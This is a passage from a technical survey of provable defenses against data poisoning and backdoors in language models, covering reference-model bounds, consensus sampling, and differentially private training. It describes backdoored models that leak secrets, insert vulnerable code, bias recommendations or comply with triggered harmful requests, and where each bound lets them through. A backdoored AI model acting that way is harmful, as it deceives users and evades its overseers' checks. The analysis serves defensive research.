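A larger reference model that takes the prompt as input can account for relevance and cover more topics. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a defense of this kind designed for backdoors. For each token, it divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's. If the ratio is 20 or more, it replaces the token with one from the reference model.

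The tests covered five backdoors from earlier papers, including ones that made the model steer sentiment, promote a brand, insert code or answer harmful requests. The attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without the defense and in at most 3% with it. Helpfulness scores barely changed, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. The reference model could itself contain a backdoor, as long as a different attacker had planted it.

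Li and colleagues' rule implies a bound when the models sample, though they don't prove one. A token reaches the output either because the suspect model proposed it with less than 20 times the reference's probability or because the reference supplied it. Its total probability is therefore below 21 times the reference's, an allowance of about 4.4 bits per token. Over 100 tokens that adds up to 439 bits, far too many to guarantee anything about a whole response. Their experiments used greedy decoding, where this bound doesn't apply, so the low success rates are evidence about those five attacks only. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that the same signal was weak and inconsistent in agents that work through several steps, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did.

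He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do prove a bound for open-ended text, again to prevent copying. At each token they mix a large "risky" model p with a small safe model q:

new probability of a token ∝ q^w · p^(1−w)

They choose the smallest weight w between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within that token's allowance, and the allowances add up to a total for the whole response. In one test, they combined Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. With settings that removed at least three quarters of the excess copying, up to 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower.

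As with VALID, the proof doesn't depend on how the large model was trained, so it would also cover a poisoned one. But the main version limits the *average* log-ratio instead of the largest. Suppose the safe model produces a bad output once in a billion tries. A system could produce it 1% of the time with an average log-ratio of only 0.22 bits, although the largest would be at least 23 bits. He and colleagues' smallest setting allows 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, or 20 in total. An average of 20 bits would permit this bad output about 70% of the time. They also tested a version that limits the largest log-ratio, and it wrote more fluently but less accurately.

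Two other design choices suit copyright better than poisoning. Copying tends to begin early in a response, so the method tightens the allowance at the start when the prompt looks memorized, and it carries unused allowance over to later tokens. A backdoored model could generate 100 ordinary tokens that are likely under both models, then use the accumulated allowance for a harmful ending. The safe model is also trained on openly licensed text, which solves the copyright problem, but an attacker can publish poisoned text under an open license.

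### How the bounds handle the five backdoors

Backdoor A, the random gibberish, can get past VALID because the poisoned model gives each particular string such a low probability. Suppose the poisoned model chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens and the guide gives each chosen token a probability of about 1/500,000. The ratio is 10, or 3.3 bits per token, which is below the medical threshold of 5.35, so the system would release the gibberish. Emde and colleagues deliberately leave unintelligible text out of the set of outputs they try to prevent. A fixed total allowance would easily catch 400 random tokens, since their log-ratio would be about 1,300 bits.

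VALID does better on backdoor B if the harmful request is off-topic. Suppose a trigger makes a medical chatbot explain how to build a bomb. If the poisoned model gives its tokens a typical probability of 0.5 and the guide gives them 1/1,000, the log-ratio is about 9 bits per token and the system rejects the answer. For the answer to be accepted, the poisoned model would have to vary its wording so much that its typical token had a probability of about 0.04, which is hard to do in coherent instructions. VALID does less well on dangerous medical advice, because the guide has learned to give medical advice a higher probability.

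For backdoors C and D, the reference model often produces what the attacker wants. If a clean model writes exploitable code in 19% of cases, as DeepSeek-R1 did in CrowdStrike's tests, an allowance of 2.4 bits makes the bound useless because it permits a poisoned model to do so every time. A favorable mention of Tesla in an answer about electric cars needs no larger an allowance. Length normalization weakens the bound further because it averages the effect of a short payload over a long answer. If a company's name adds 20 bits to the log-ratio of a 100-token answer, the average rises by only 0.2 bits per token.

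A fixed total allowance helps most against Backdoor E. A reference model without the attacker's code has about one chance in 2³² of writing a text that encodes the right 32-bit secret. With a total allowance of 10 bits, the poisoned system's chance is at most about one in 4 million, even though nobody can recognize the encoded texts. The attacker could still send a few bits of the secret in each of several answers. An allowance of 5.35 bits per token doesn't give this protection, because the scheme that Meier and colleagues tested needs only one bit per token.

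## Releasing only text that several models find likely

A defender without a trusted reference model can still rely on most of the shard models being clean. The simplest method is to release the answer of a randomly chosen shard model. If r of the n models are corrupted, they add at most r/n to the risk of a bad output. The system always answers, but with one corrupted model out of 20, a backdoor can fire 5% of the time. Cutting the added risk from a single poisoned record to one in a million would take a million shard models.

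### Consensus sampling

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues first posted a method that does much better when clean models almost never produce the bad output. It uses the fact that a language model can score any text, including text another model wrote, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens. The defender chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the number of attempts. For each prompt, the system works as follows:

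1. Pick one of the n models at random and have it write a complete answer y.
2. Have all n models compute their probability of writing y.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all n.
4. If y is not released, start again. After R failures, abstain.

If all the models assign an answer about the same probability, the ratio is close to 1. If only a few corrupted models assign it a high probability, the ratio is close to 0. Setting s = n makes the ratio always 1, which is equivalent to choosing a model at random. Setting s = 1 gives the rule that Vyas and colleagues used for copyright, with a limit on the number of attempts.

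Take three models and a harmful request with a trigger. Model 3 has backdoor B, which makes it comply, and s is 2.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the lowest two | Average of all | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 60% | 40% | 0.5% | 20.25% | 33.5% | 60% |
| "Sorry, I won't do that." | 40% | 60% | 0.5% | 20.25% | 33.5% | 60% |
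| Harmful instructions | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 99% | 0.0001% | 33% | 0.0003% |

The system draws the harmful answer a third of the time but almost always rejects it. With R = 10, it releases the harmful answer about 2.5 times in a million and abstains 0.6% of the time. If it instead answered with a model picked at random, it would release the harmful answer 33% of the time.

### Why the risk stays low

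The proof uses f(y), the average of all n probabilities of y, and g(y), the average of the s lowest.

1. In any one round, the system draws y with probability f(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). It therefore releases y with probability g(y).
2. Take any group S of s models. The s lowest probabilities can't have a higher average than the probabilities from S, so g(y) is at most the average probability that the models in S give to y.
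3. Adding this up over all y in U shows that a round releases a bad output with at most the average risk of the models in S.
4. There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average.

Since S can be any group of s models, it can be the safest one for this prompt and this U:

risk of the system ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

In the example, the two safest models have a risk of one in a million, so with R = 10 the bound is ten in a million.

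To apply this to a partition ensemble with a poisoning budget of r, set s = n − r. At least n − r shard models are then the same as in the clean ensemble. Their average risk is at most n/(n − r) times the average over the whole clean ensemble, so

p_D′(U | x) ≤ R · n/(n − r) · p̄_D(U | x) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r

where p̄_D(U | x) is the average risk of the clean shard models on prompt x. For 20 models, r = 5 and R = 10, the factor is about 13. This is a relative guarantee of the looser kind.

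The bound holds for every prompt and every U, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behavior. The models also don't have to write matching answers, which a vote would require.

The factor is also fixed in advance, whereas the bound for CP-Δ loosens as the models diverge. When a poisoned model produced the bad text on all but one in a billion tries, CP-Δ released that text half the time. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and R = 10 would release it at most ten times in a billion tries and nearly always abstain.

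Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that if s of the n models are safe on a prompt containing a backdoor trigger, the system is too, so an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s models. They expect the method to help less against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. The same problem arises if all the shard models inherit a backdoor from a shared pretrained base.

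"Safe" here has to mean very low risk, because the bound multiplies that risk by R. In a talk about the method, Adam Kalai said that today's models may have about a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and that multiplying such a number by 10 isn't very useful. Kalai and colleagues have in mind harms that a well-behaved model would almost never cause, such as hiding a secret message in a picture.

### Tests with hidden messages

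The first of two experiments used random 64-bit strings instead of language. One safe source produced 0s and 1s with equal probability, and another produced 1s 52% of the time. An unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits at fixed positions. With s = 2, longer secrets got through less often, as the theorem predicts. Safe sources produce a one-bit secret by chance about half the time, so there is little to suppress. They produce a given 16-bit secret about once in 65,000 tries, so even with R = 5 the system can release it only about once in 10,000.

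The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images from tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each of its images. The third source's images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of them.

| Method | Abstained | Released a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random source | 0% | 33% |
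| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

This was an easy test, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0, which made its images easy to reject. In this setup, the theory predicts that each round releases an image half the time, so the method should abstain on 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6% of prompts after one, two, three and four rounds. The measured rates are compatible with that, given that there were only 30 prompts.

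### How often the system abstains

Each round releases some answer with probability Z = Σ_y g(y), so the chance of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)^R. Corrupted models can lower Z by giving almost no probability to the clean models' answers. Kalai and colleagues limit this effect when more than half the models are safe. For a group of models, the overlap Δ is the sum over all texts of the lowest probability that any model in the group gives to that text. If s > n/2, and some n − s + 1 of the safe models have overlap Δ, then

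P(abstain) ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R

If we rank the models by the probability they assign to a text y, only n − s models rank above the lowest s, so any group of n − s + 1 must include one of the lowest s. The s-th lowest probability is therefore at least as high as the lowest probability in the group. Since g(y) is at least 1/s times the s-th lowest probability, summing over y gives Z ≥ Δ/s.

With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe models, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35% for R = 10 and first falls below 1% at R = 44. The theorem's lower bound on Z can be well below the true value. If 15 of 20 models are clean and identical, and the other five give zero probability to everything the clean ones write, the theorem guarantees only Z ≥ 1/15, but Z is 2/3.

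Choosing a smaller s protects against more corrupted models but makes it easier for an attacker to force the system to abstain. An attacker who corrupts at least s models can make the system abstain every time by having those models assign zero probability to everything the other models write. With s = n − r, this becomes possible once r reaches n/2, the same limit as for a majority vote. With s = 1, a single corrupted model is enough. In the three-model example, changing s from 2 to 1 would lower Z from about 40% to 1%, and with R = 10 the system would abstain 90% of the time.

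No sampling rule can avoid this trade-off. Any rule that keeps the risk within R times that of the s safest models, for every possible U, must release each text y with probability at most R · g(y). Summed over all texts, these probabilities come to at most R · Z, so the rule can answer at most that fraction of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that their method gives the best possible combination of worst-case risk and abstention.

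### Long answers

The main obstacle is that two good language models may hardly overlap at all on long answers. Vyas and colleagues measured an average allowance of 0.508 bits per token for a pair of models with 125 million parameters, compared with 0.228 bits for their larger pair. If every token cost this much, the overlap would shrink as follows:

| Length of answer | Overlap at 0.228 bits per token | Overlap at 0.508 bits per token |
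|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 85% | 70% |
| 20 tokens | 4% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100 tokens | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

At the last of these, the system would almost always abstain. Real overlap may shrink more slowly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model adapts to the text already written, so if an answer starts with one style of punctuation, another model may well continue in that style even if it would have started differently. They expect more overlap on narrow questions, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

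Narang and colleagues tested consensus sampling on actual language models. In one experiment, two models had learned to end every answer with a joke, but one also began every answer with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests. The models may have assigned similar probabilities to most of what came after the first word, but neither would have produced the other's complete answer.

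Another experiment used R = 20 and four models, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice and three on good advice. With s = 1, the system answered 2 of 80 medical requests. With s = 3, it answered 78, and only one answer was bad. A randomly chosen model would have given bad advice about 15% of the time. These results support the theory's prediction that one bad model can block nearly everything when s = 1 but not when s = 3.

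The theorem's guarantee was much weaker than the experimental result. The three good models still gave bad advice on 4% of requests on average, so with R = 20 the proven limit was 83%. Those three models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. Shard models trained on separate records would probably overlap less and abstain more.

Kalai and colleagues suggest two ways to abstain less. One is to have a small trusted model write the answer, using short hints from the large models, so that the candidates all come from similar distributions. The other is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This also multiplies the proven bound on risk by 2^L, so making up for a loss of 20 bits would raise that bound by a factor of about a million.

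### Applying the rule to each token

A defender could instead apply the rule one token at a time. The vocabulary is small enough to calculate g for every token, so the system can rescale these values to sum to 1 and sample from them without rejection. It abstains only if no token has a positive g. But the rescaling multiplies the bound by 1/Z at every token, so small overlap between the models now raises the bound on risk instead of the abstention rate. Over 100 tokens at 0.228 bits each, the total factor is about 7 million.

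Corrupted models also do more damage when the method works token by token. In the example with 15 identical clean models and five corrupted ones, Z is 2/3, so one round in three fails when the method works on whole answers. Token by token, the same Z gives a factor of 1.5 at every step, which compounds to about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 tokens.

When s is greater than 1, applying the bound to single tokens instead of whole answers weakens the guarantee further. The whole-answer bound compares the system with a group of safe models that each write a complete answer. The single-token bound compares it with a process that picks a safe model at random to write each token. The resulting mixture of tokens might form a harmful sentence even if no safe model would write one by itself.

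In experiments by Narang and colleagues, a system that kept the lowest of the models' probabilities at each token answered every request. None of its 320 answers used "Eagle:" or "Topaz:", and 305 kept the joke. In the medical test, however, it gave bad advice in 10% of answers with one bad model out of four, and in 16% with two or three. The good models by themselves gave bad advice in 2.5% to 6% of answers.

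A less strict version used the second-lowest probability. Of 80 answers, 1 was bad with one bad model, 13 with two, and 36 with three. Such a rule works well only if the defender is right about how many models an attacker can corrupt.

### Repeated queries

The guarantee applies to one query. Kalai and colleagues prove that an attack through corrupted models is equivalent to one in which the clean models write R drafts and the attacker can influence only which draft the system releases, or whether it abstains. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, so a single response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the clean models would reveal. With R = 10, this is about 3.5 bits, so an attacker would need at least ten responses to send a 32-bit secret.

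If a user asks again after an abstention, the effect is the same as raising R. Ten tries with R = 4 have the same bound as one try with R = 40, so a defender should count retries when choosing R.

### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. If all R attempts fail, the system keeps up to s of the rejected answers, choosing those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it releases the answer with the largest total.

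The risk bound gets a second term:

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the chance that this last step releases a bad output. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. That is true if Z is reasonably large. On long answers, where Z may be one in a million, the term stays close to ρ unless R runs into the millions. The guarantee is then weakest in exactly the cases where ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained.

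The last step also favors answers that a few models find extremely likely, a pattern typical of a backdoor. In the three-model example with R = 2, the new method would release the harmful instructions 28% of the time, while ordinary consensus sampling would release them less than twice in a million tries. If both attempts fail and at least one of them produced the harmful instructions, the last step selects them because model 3 gives them a probability of 99%.

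Cui and colleagues tested their method with simulated unsafe models and report much better results than for consensus sampling. When fewer than half the models were unsafe, their method had a "safe rate" of 83%, compared with 20% for consensus sampling. But this rate is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so it counts abstentions as failures, and consensus sampling abstained on 72% of requests. By subtraction, consensus sampling released an unsafe model's answer on about 8% of requests, and the new method did so on 17%. The new method does look better if one counts only released answers, because 28% of those came from unsafe models under consensus sampling, compared with 17% under the new method.

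Neither figure measures harm directly. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is designed to release such an answer if it is also likely under the safe models.

### Rare and common bad outputs

Consensus sampling works very well against backdoor A, the random gibberish. Clean models give almost no probability to random tokens, and R times that probability is still negligible. Unlike with VALID, spreading the probability over many strings doesn't help the attacker unless the clean models give those strings about as much probability.

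This method also suits Backdoor E. With R = 10, the chance of releasing a text that encodes the right 32-bit secret is at most about one in 430 million per answer. For both backdoors, it is hard to get any answer when the text is long.

The method handles backdoor B well if the clean models reliably refuse harmful requests. Refusals are short and similar, so the models' outputs overlap more than on most prompts, and the system can return a fixed refusal whenever it would otherwise abstain. But if the clean models comply with 1% of harmful requests, R = 10 allows a compliance rate of at least 10%.

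For backdoor C, the bound is strong if clean models almost never write the particular hidden vulnerability. Like the bounds relative to a reference model, it is of little use against ordinary flaws that clean models often produce. Programs also tend to be long, which makes abstention likely.

Backdoor D, a small bias, fits the guarantee worst. Suppose 19 of 20 models recommend Tesla 30% of the time and one corrupted model always does. With s = 19 and R = 4, the theorem's limit is 120%, but only about 31% of released answers actually recommend Tesla. The corrupted model causes this small increase by giving zero probability to all other recommendations, which makes the system reject them slightly more often.

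Narang and colleagues found that bias can survive consensus sampling in practice. They trained two models with hidden preferences for pandas and eagles, then asked for a favorite animal. Consensus sampling rarely abstained on these short answers, but its answers reflected the hidden preferences more than those produced by their rule that falls back on the base model.

For a common behavior like this, choosing a shard model at random gives the more useful guarantee. One corrupted model out of 20 can raise the rate of Tesla recommendations by at most 5 percentage points, however often the clean models recommend Tesla.

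## Differential privacy as a bound on what poisoned data can change

The ensembles described so far split the records among shard models, so a poisoned record can affect only one of them. With differential privacy, a defender can train a single model on all the data and still limit what each record can change. It was designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. If training would have produced much the same model without a person's record, nobody can learn much about that person from the model. The same limit applies to a record that an attacker wrote.

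The training procedure has to be random. Write M(D) for the model it produces from dataset D. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with ε = 2 it is about 7.4.

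The usual way to train a neural network like this is DP-SGD, which works as follows at each training step:

1. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient, which describes how to change the weights so that the model predicts that example better.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise to the sum, and update the weights.

Step 2 limits how far one example can push the model, and the noise in step 3 hides a push of that size.

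### The bound for r poisoned records

To cover r poisoned records, we can change them one at a time. Let p₀ be the probability of some result with clean data, and p_k its probability after k changes. Then

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

and so on. After r changes, the δ terms add up to a geometric series.

The result can also be a bad output, because generating text from the finished model doesn't use the training data again. If p_D(U | x) now counts the randomness of training as well as that of sampling, then

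p_D′(U | x) ≤ e^(rε) · p_D(U | x) + δ · (e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r

This is the looser kind of relative guarantee, and it holds for every U, so the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proved this bound for any bounded cost that an attacker tries to minimize. Setting the cost to minus the probability of a bad output gives the version above. When δ is zero, an attacker must poison at least (ln τ)/ε records to make a bad output τ times as likely.

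In Ma and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the training data and the whole procedure but not the random noise. Majority-vote certificates, by contrast, hold even if the attacker knows the random numbers in advance. Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner. The attacks succeeded when they changed enough records, but did less damage than the theorem allows.

### An average over training runs

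The bound applies to the training procedure, but the defender releases only one of the models that procedure could have produced. Suppose the bound limits the probability of a bad output to one in a million. It would hold if every possible model produced that output once in a million tries. It would also hold if one training run in a million produced a model with a perfect backdoor and all the other runs produced harmless models.

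The bound does limit the odds of getting a bad model. At most one training run in 10,000 can produce a model that gives the bad output more than 1% of the time, since otherwise the average probability across runs would be above one in a million. But there is no vote margin to check when a triggered prompt arrives, so the system has no signal for when to abstain.

The inequality holds for any prompt x that doesn't depend on how training turned out. Backdoor triggers qualify because the attacker chooses them before training. The guarantee also applies if the attacker searches the finished model for prompts that make it misbehave, because the search only processes the output of private training, and processing can't weaken the guarantee. But the clean baseline is then the success rate of the same search against a model trained on clean data. If a search for jailbreaks succeeds against clean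 models 10% of the time, one poisoned record at ε = 2 could raise that to 74%.

The same argument covers a conversation of any length, which counts as a single result.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Neighboring datasets differ in one sequence, which is blank in one of them, so the clean baseline is a training run with every poisoned sequence blanked out. The bound then gives these limits:

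| Poisoned sequences (r) | Factor e^(2r) | δ term | Limit for an output that clean training produces once in a billion tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 130 million |
| 5 | 22,026 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.8% | 49% |
| 12 | 26 billion | 46% | None |
| 13 | 196 billion | Above 100% | None |

The δ term caps the probability of an output that clean training would never produce. With 13 poisoned sequences, this cap exceeds 100%, so the bound no longer rules out anything. Thirteen sequences are about a billionth of the training data, which came from a collection of 13 trillion tokens.

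The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their attack are far outside this range. Even at one sequence per document, the factor would be about 10²¹⁷. Keeping the factor at 1,000 would require an ε of about 0.028, roughly 1/70 of VaultGemma's. Applying the one-record guarantee 250 times gives a looser bound than necessary, and a direct analysis of the noise would probably extend the bound to a few more sequences, but not to hundreds.

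A document can also count more than once. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and treated each copy as a separate record. They also packed documents into fixed-length sequences, which can split one document across several sequences. A poisoned document that appears seven times and spans two sequences each time affects 14 sequences, which makes the bound too weak to guarantee anything. A longer document can affect many more.

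### The cost in ability

Google's team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the same three models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the articles' claims against Wikipedia.

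| Score (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The science result is striking because VaultGemma was probably trained on the Wikipedia articles about those topics, which were all written after GPT-2 was trained.

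Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the invented facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. DP-SGD limits the influence of a rare true fact in the same way as that of a poisoned record, so some of this loss is hard to avoid.

The experiment also suggests the poisoning bound is loose. For 60 records at ε = 13, the formula allows a factor of e^780, yet the model learned nothing from them. But an attacker would choose records that are easier to learn.

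VaultGemma still seems to be the best example of private pretraining. Google Research's September 2025 announcement, *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha used it in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, to show that the method works at production scale, and Ramesh and colleagues used it in September 2026. Private fine-tuning reduces ability less than private pretraining does, but *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites drops of several points on standard language tests even when only a small share of the parameters is trained.

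### Making the text private instead of the model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it normally and make only the released text private. This is called private prediction. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, do this with a partition ensemble. Their system, PMixED, fine-tunes a copy of a public model on each of 80 shards and then chooses every token as follows:

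1. Select each shard model with a probability of 3%.
2. Mix each selected model's next-token probabilities with the public model's, using as much of the shard model as a fixed limit on their difference allows.
3. Average the mixtures and sample a token. If step 1 selected no models, sample from the public model.

On average, 2.4 shard models contribute to a token, and the public model generates about 9% of tokens alone. The system has to sample from the full distribution because the proof doesn't cover greedy decoding, where a tiny change in the probabilities could change the token with certainty.

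For poisoning, one advantage over DP-SGD is that the bound applies to the deployed ensemble itself, without averaging over training runs. This holds if training is deterministic, because the only randomness is then in the choice of tokens.

Neighboring datasets in this proof differ by a whole shard, so all the poisoned records in one shard count as one unit, and the clean baseline is the ensemble without the poisoned shards. Flemings and colleagues used ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the clean ensemble produces a bad output once in a billion tries, the upper bound on that rate is about 1 in 77,000 with one poisoned shard and 4% with two. With three, the δ term alone exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing once three different shards each contain a poisoned record.

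### How the budget runs out

A privately trained model can answer any number of questions under the same guarantee, but in private prediction every token uses some of the privacy budget. The figures for PMixED cover 1,024 tokens, or about ten 100-token answers across all users. Each token gets an equal share of the budget, so with more tokens each share is smaller and the text moves closer to what the public model would write.

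How much this reduces performance depends on the setting. In tests on Wikipedia text, PMixED had a perplexity of 32.0, compared with 38.6 for the public model and 25.1 for a normally fine-tuned one. Extending the budget to 8,192 tokens added only 1.6 points. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested PMixED with less data and a stricter privacy target. Without privacy, its ensemble is more accurate than the public model. Even on a generous reading of its privacy budget, PMixED kept only 56% of that gain when the budget had to last for 100 tokens, and 3% when it had to last for a million. In the million-token setting, 85% of the tokens came from the public model alone.

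Privacy requires all answers to share one budget because someone could combine information from many of them. A defender concerned only with poisoning could give each answer its own budget and add up the risks, which would let the shard models contribute more.

*Submix* instead measures each token's privacy loss by how much the next-token probabilities would change if one part of the data were removed. Tokens that the models agree on use almost none of the privacy budget. Once any part's budget runs out, the public model generates all remaining tokens. Over 1,024 tokens, this method reduced perplexity from 37.5 to 26.9, compared with 20.0 for normal fine-tuning. The paper reports this result at ε = 2 under a different privacy definition, which converts to about ε = 13.5 under the definition used here with δ = 10⁻⁵.

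Suppose one of eight parts is poisoned, and its models always write a certain bad token after the trigger. Removing that part would lower the token's probability from about 12% to almost zero. A change that large would use up the whole budget, so the system switches to the public model before releasing the token. The switch is permanent, so the attacker can use the trigger to turn off the fine-tuned models for everyone. If every part contains the backdoor, removing one makes little difference, and the system releases the bad token.

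Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, reduce the privacy loss in another way. They put sensitive examples into a model's prompt and have it write similar ones. Whenever a model that hasn't seen the examples makes nearly the same prediction, the system takes the token from that model, which adds no privacy loss. For highly structured data, only about 20% of tokens had to be generated using the sensitive examples. Training a new model on the synthetic text doesn't use the sensitive examples again, so the poisoning bound also holds for the new model, however many questions it answers.

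### A privacy guarantee that doesn't limit poisoning

By the same measure, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method kept 98% of its ensemble's gain at every length from 100 to a million tokens. It uses a different definition, called PAC privacy. The system picks one of its 128 models at random, and the secret is which one it picked. The guarantee is

I(S; Y) ≤ bT

where I(S; Y) is the mutual information between the secret S and the released text Y, T is the number of tokens, and b is the budget per token. In other words, the text reveals very little about which model the system picked. When all 128 models vote for the same token, the system adds no noise.

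This definition does not compare the system with one trained without a given record, as a poisoning bound must. In one of their experiments, they planted a text in the data of 64 of the models and forced those models to reproduce it. With a tight budget, the system wrote the planted token about half the time, whether or not the model it had picked was one of the 64. The planted text therefore still appeared in the output, even though an observer learned nothing about the secret.

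The system limits poisoning by choosing only among the public model's 200 most likely tokens at each position. No number of poisoned records can make it write a token outside that set. The planted texts made of unusual tokens never appeared.

### Rare outputs and small biases

The bound from private training works best for backdoors A and E, where clean models almost never produce the bad output. If clean training leads to gibberish (backdoor A) once in a billion tries, five poisoned sequences at VaultGemma's settings can raise that to at most 1 in 45,000.

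For backdoor E, five poisoned sequences can raise the chance of encoding the right 32-bit secret from 1 in 2³² to at most about 1 in 180,000. The limit also holds when the secret is spread over many answers, because decoding them is post-processing. Consensus sampling is weaker here because it can leak a few more bits with each answer.

For backdoor B, the protection depends on how reliably the clean model refuses. If the clean model complies with 0.1% of harmful requests, two poisoned sequences could raise that to 5.5% and three to 40%. For backdoor C, as with consensus sampling, the bound helps only against flaws that clean models almost never write.

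The bound is nearly useless against backdoor D. Suppose clean models recommend Tesla 30% of the time. Multiplying by 7.4 gives more than 100%, but the bound of Ma and colleagues also applies to the 70% of answers that don't recommend Tesla. Their share can shrink by a factor of at most 7.4, to 9.5%, so one poisoned sequence could raise the rate of recommendations to about 90%. To limit the increase to 3 percentage points, r times ε would have to be about 0.1. Answering with one of 20 shard models, chosen at random, limits the increase from one poisoned record to 5 percentage points without adding noise to training.

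## What a shared pretrained model leaves uncertified

VaultGemma's guarantee is rare because it covers pretraining. In most partition ensembles for text, the defender fine-tunes every shard model from the same pretrained base, and the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

Write shard model i as

f_i = A(B, D_i)

where B is the base, D_i is the fine-tuning data in part i, and A is the fine-tuning procedure. The counting argument lets the attacker change the D_i but keeps B fixed. One changed fine-tuning record alters one D_i, and so at most one vote. One changed pretraining record alters B, which all n models share, so it could alter every vote. The certified budget for pretraining records is therefore zero, however large the lead.

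Suppose an attacker planted backdoor B in the base model, and a defender fine-tunes 20 copies of it on clean data. All 20 models comply with a harmful request that contains the trigger. The 20–0 vote certifies the answer against nine poisoned records. When an attacker got this result by poisoning all 20 shards, the clean dataset was outside the certificate's range. Here the fine-tuning data is already clean, so the proof applies in full, and the ensemble would have complied even if someone had changed any nine fine-tuning records. Requiring a higher minimum budget doesn't help, because the harmful answer already has the highest budget that 20 models can certify.

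Ghitu and Wicker limit their preference-training certificates to "manipulations of preference datasets". *VaultGemma* similarly warns that if a developer uses differential privacy only in fine-tuning, the label "private" applies only to the fine-tuning data, although most of a model's training data comes from pretraining.

### Do backdoors survive clean training?

The gap matters more because clean fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training. Souly and colleagues later trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches.

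*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test so far. Hu and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and mentioned that file paths containing "anthropic" require a certain command. That command downloads and runs a script the attacker controls. Hu and colleagues then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into command-line agents.

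These are the results on requests with new "anthropic" paths. The last column shows how many of 20 shard models would, on average, write the command if each had the same attack rate and sampled independently.

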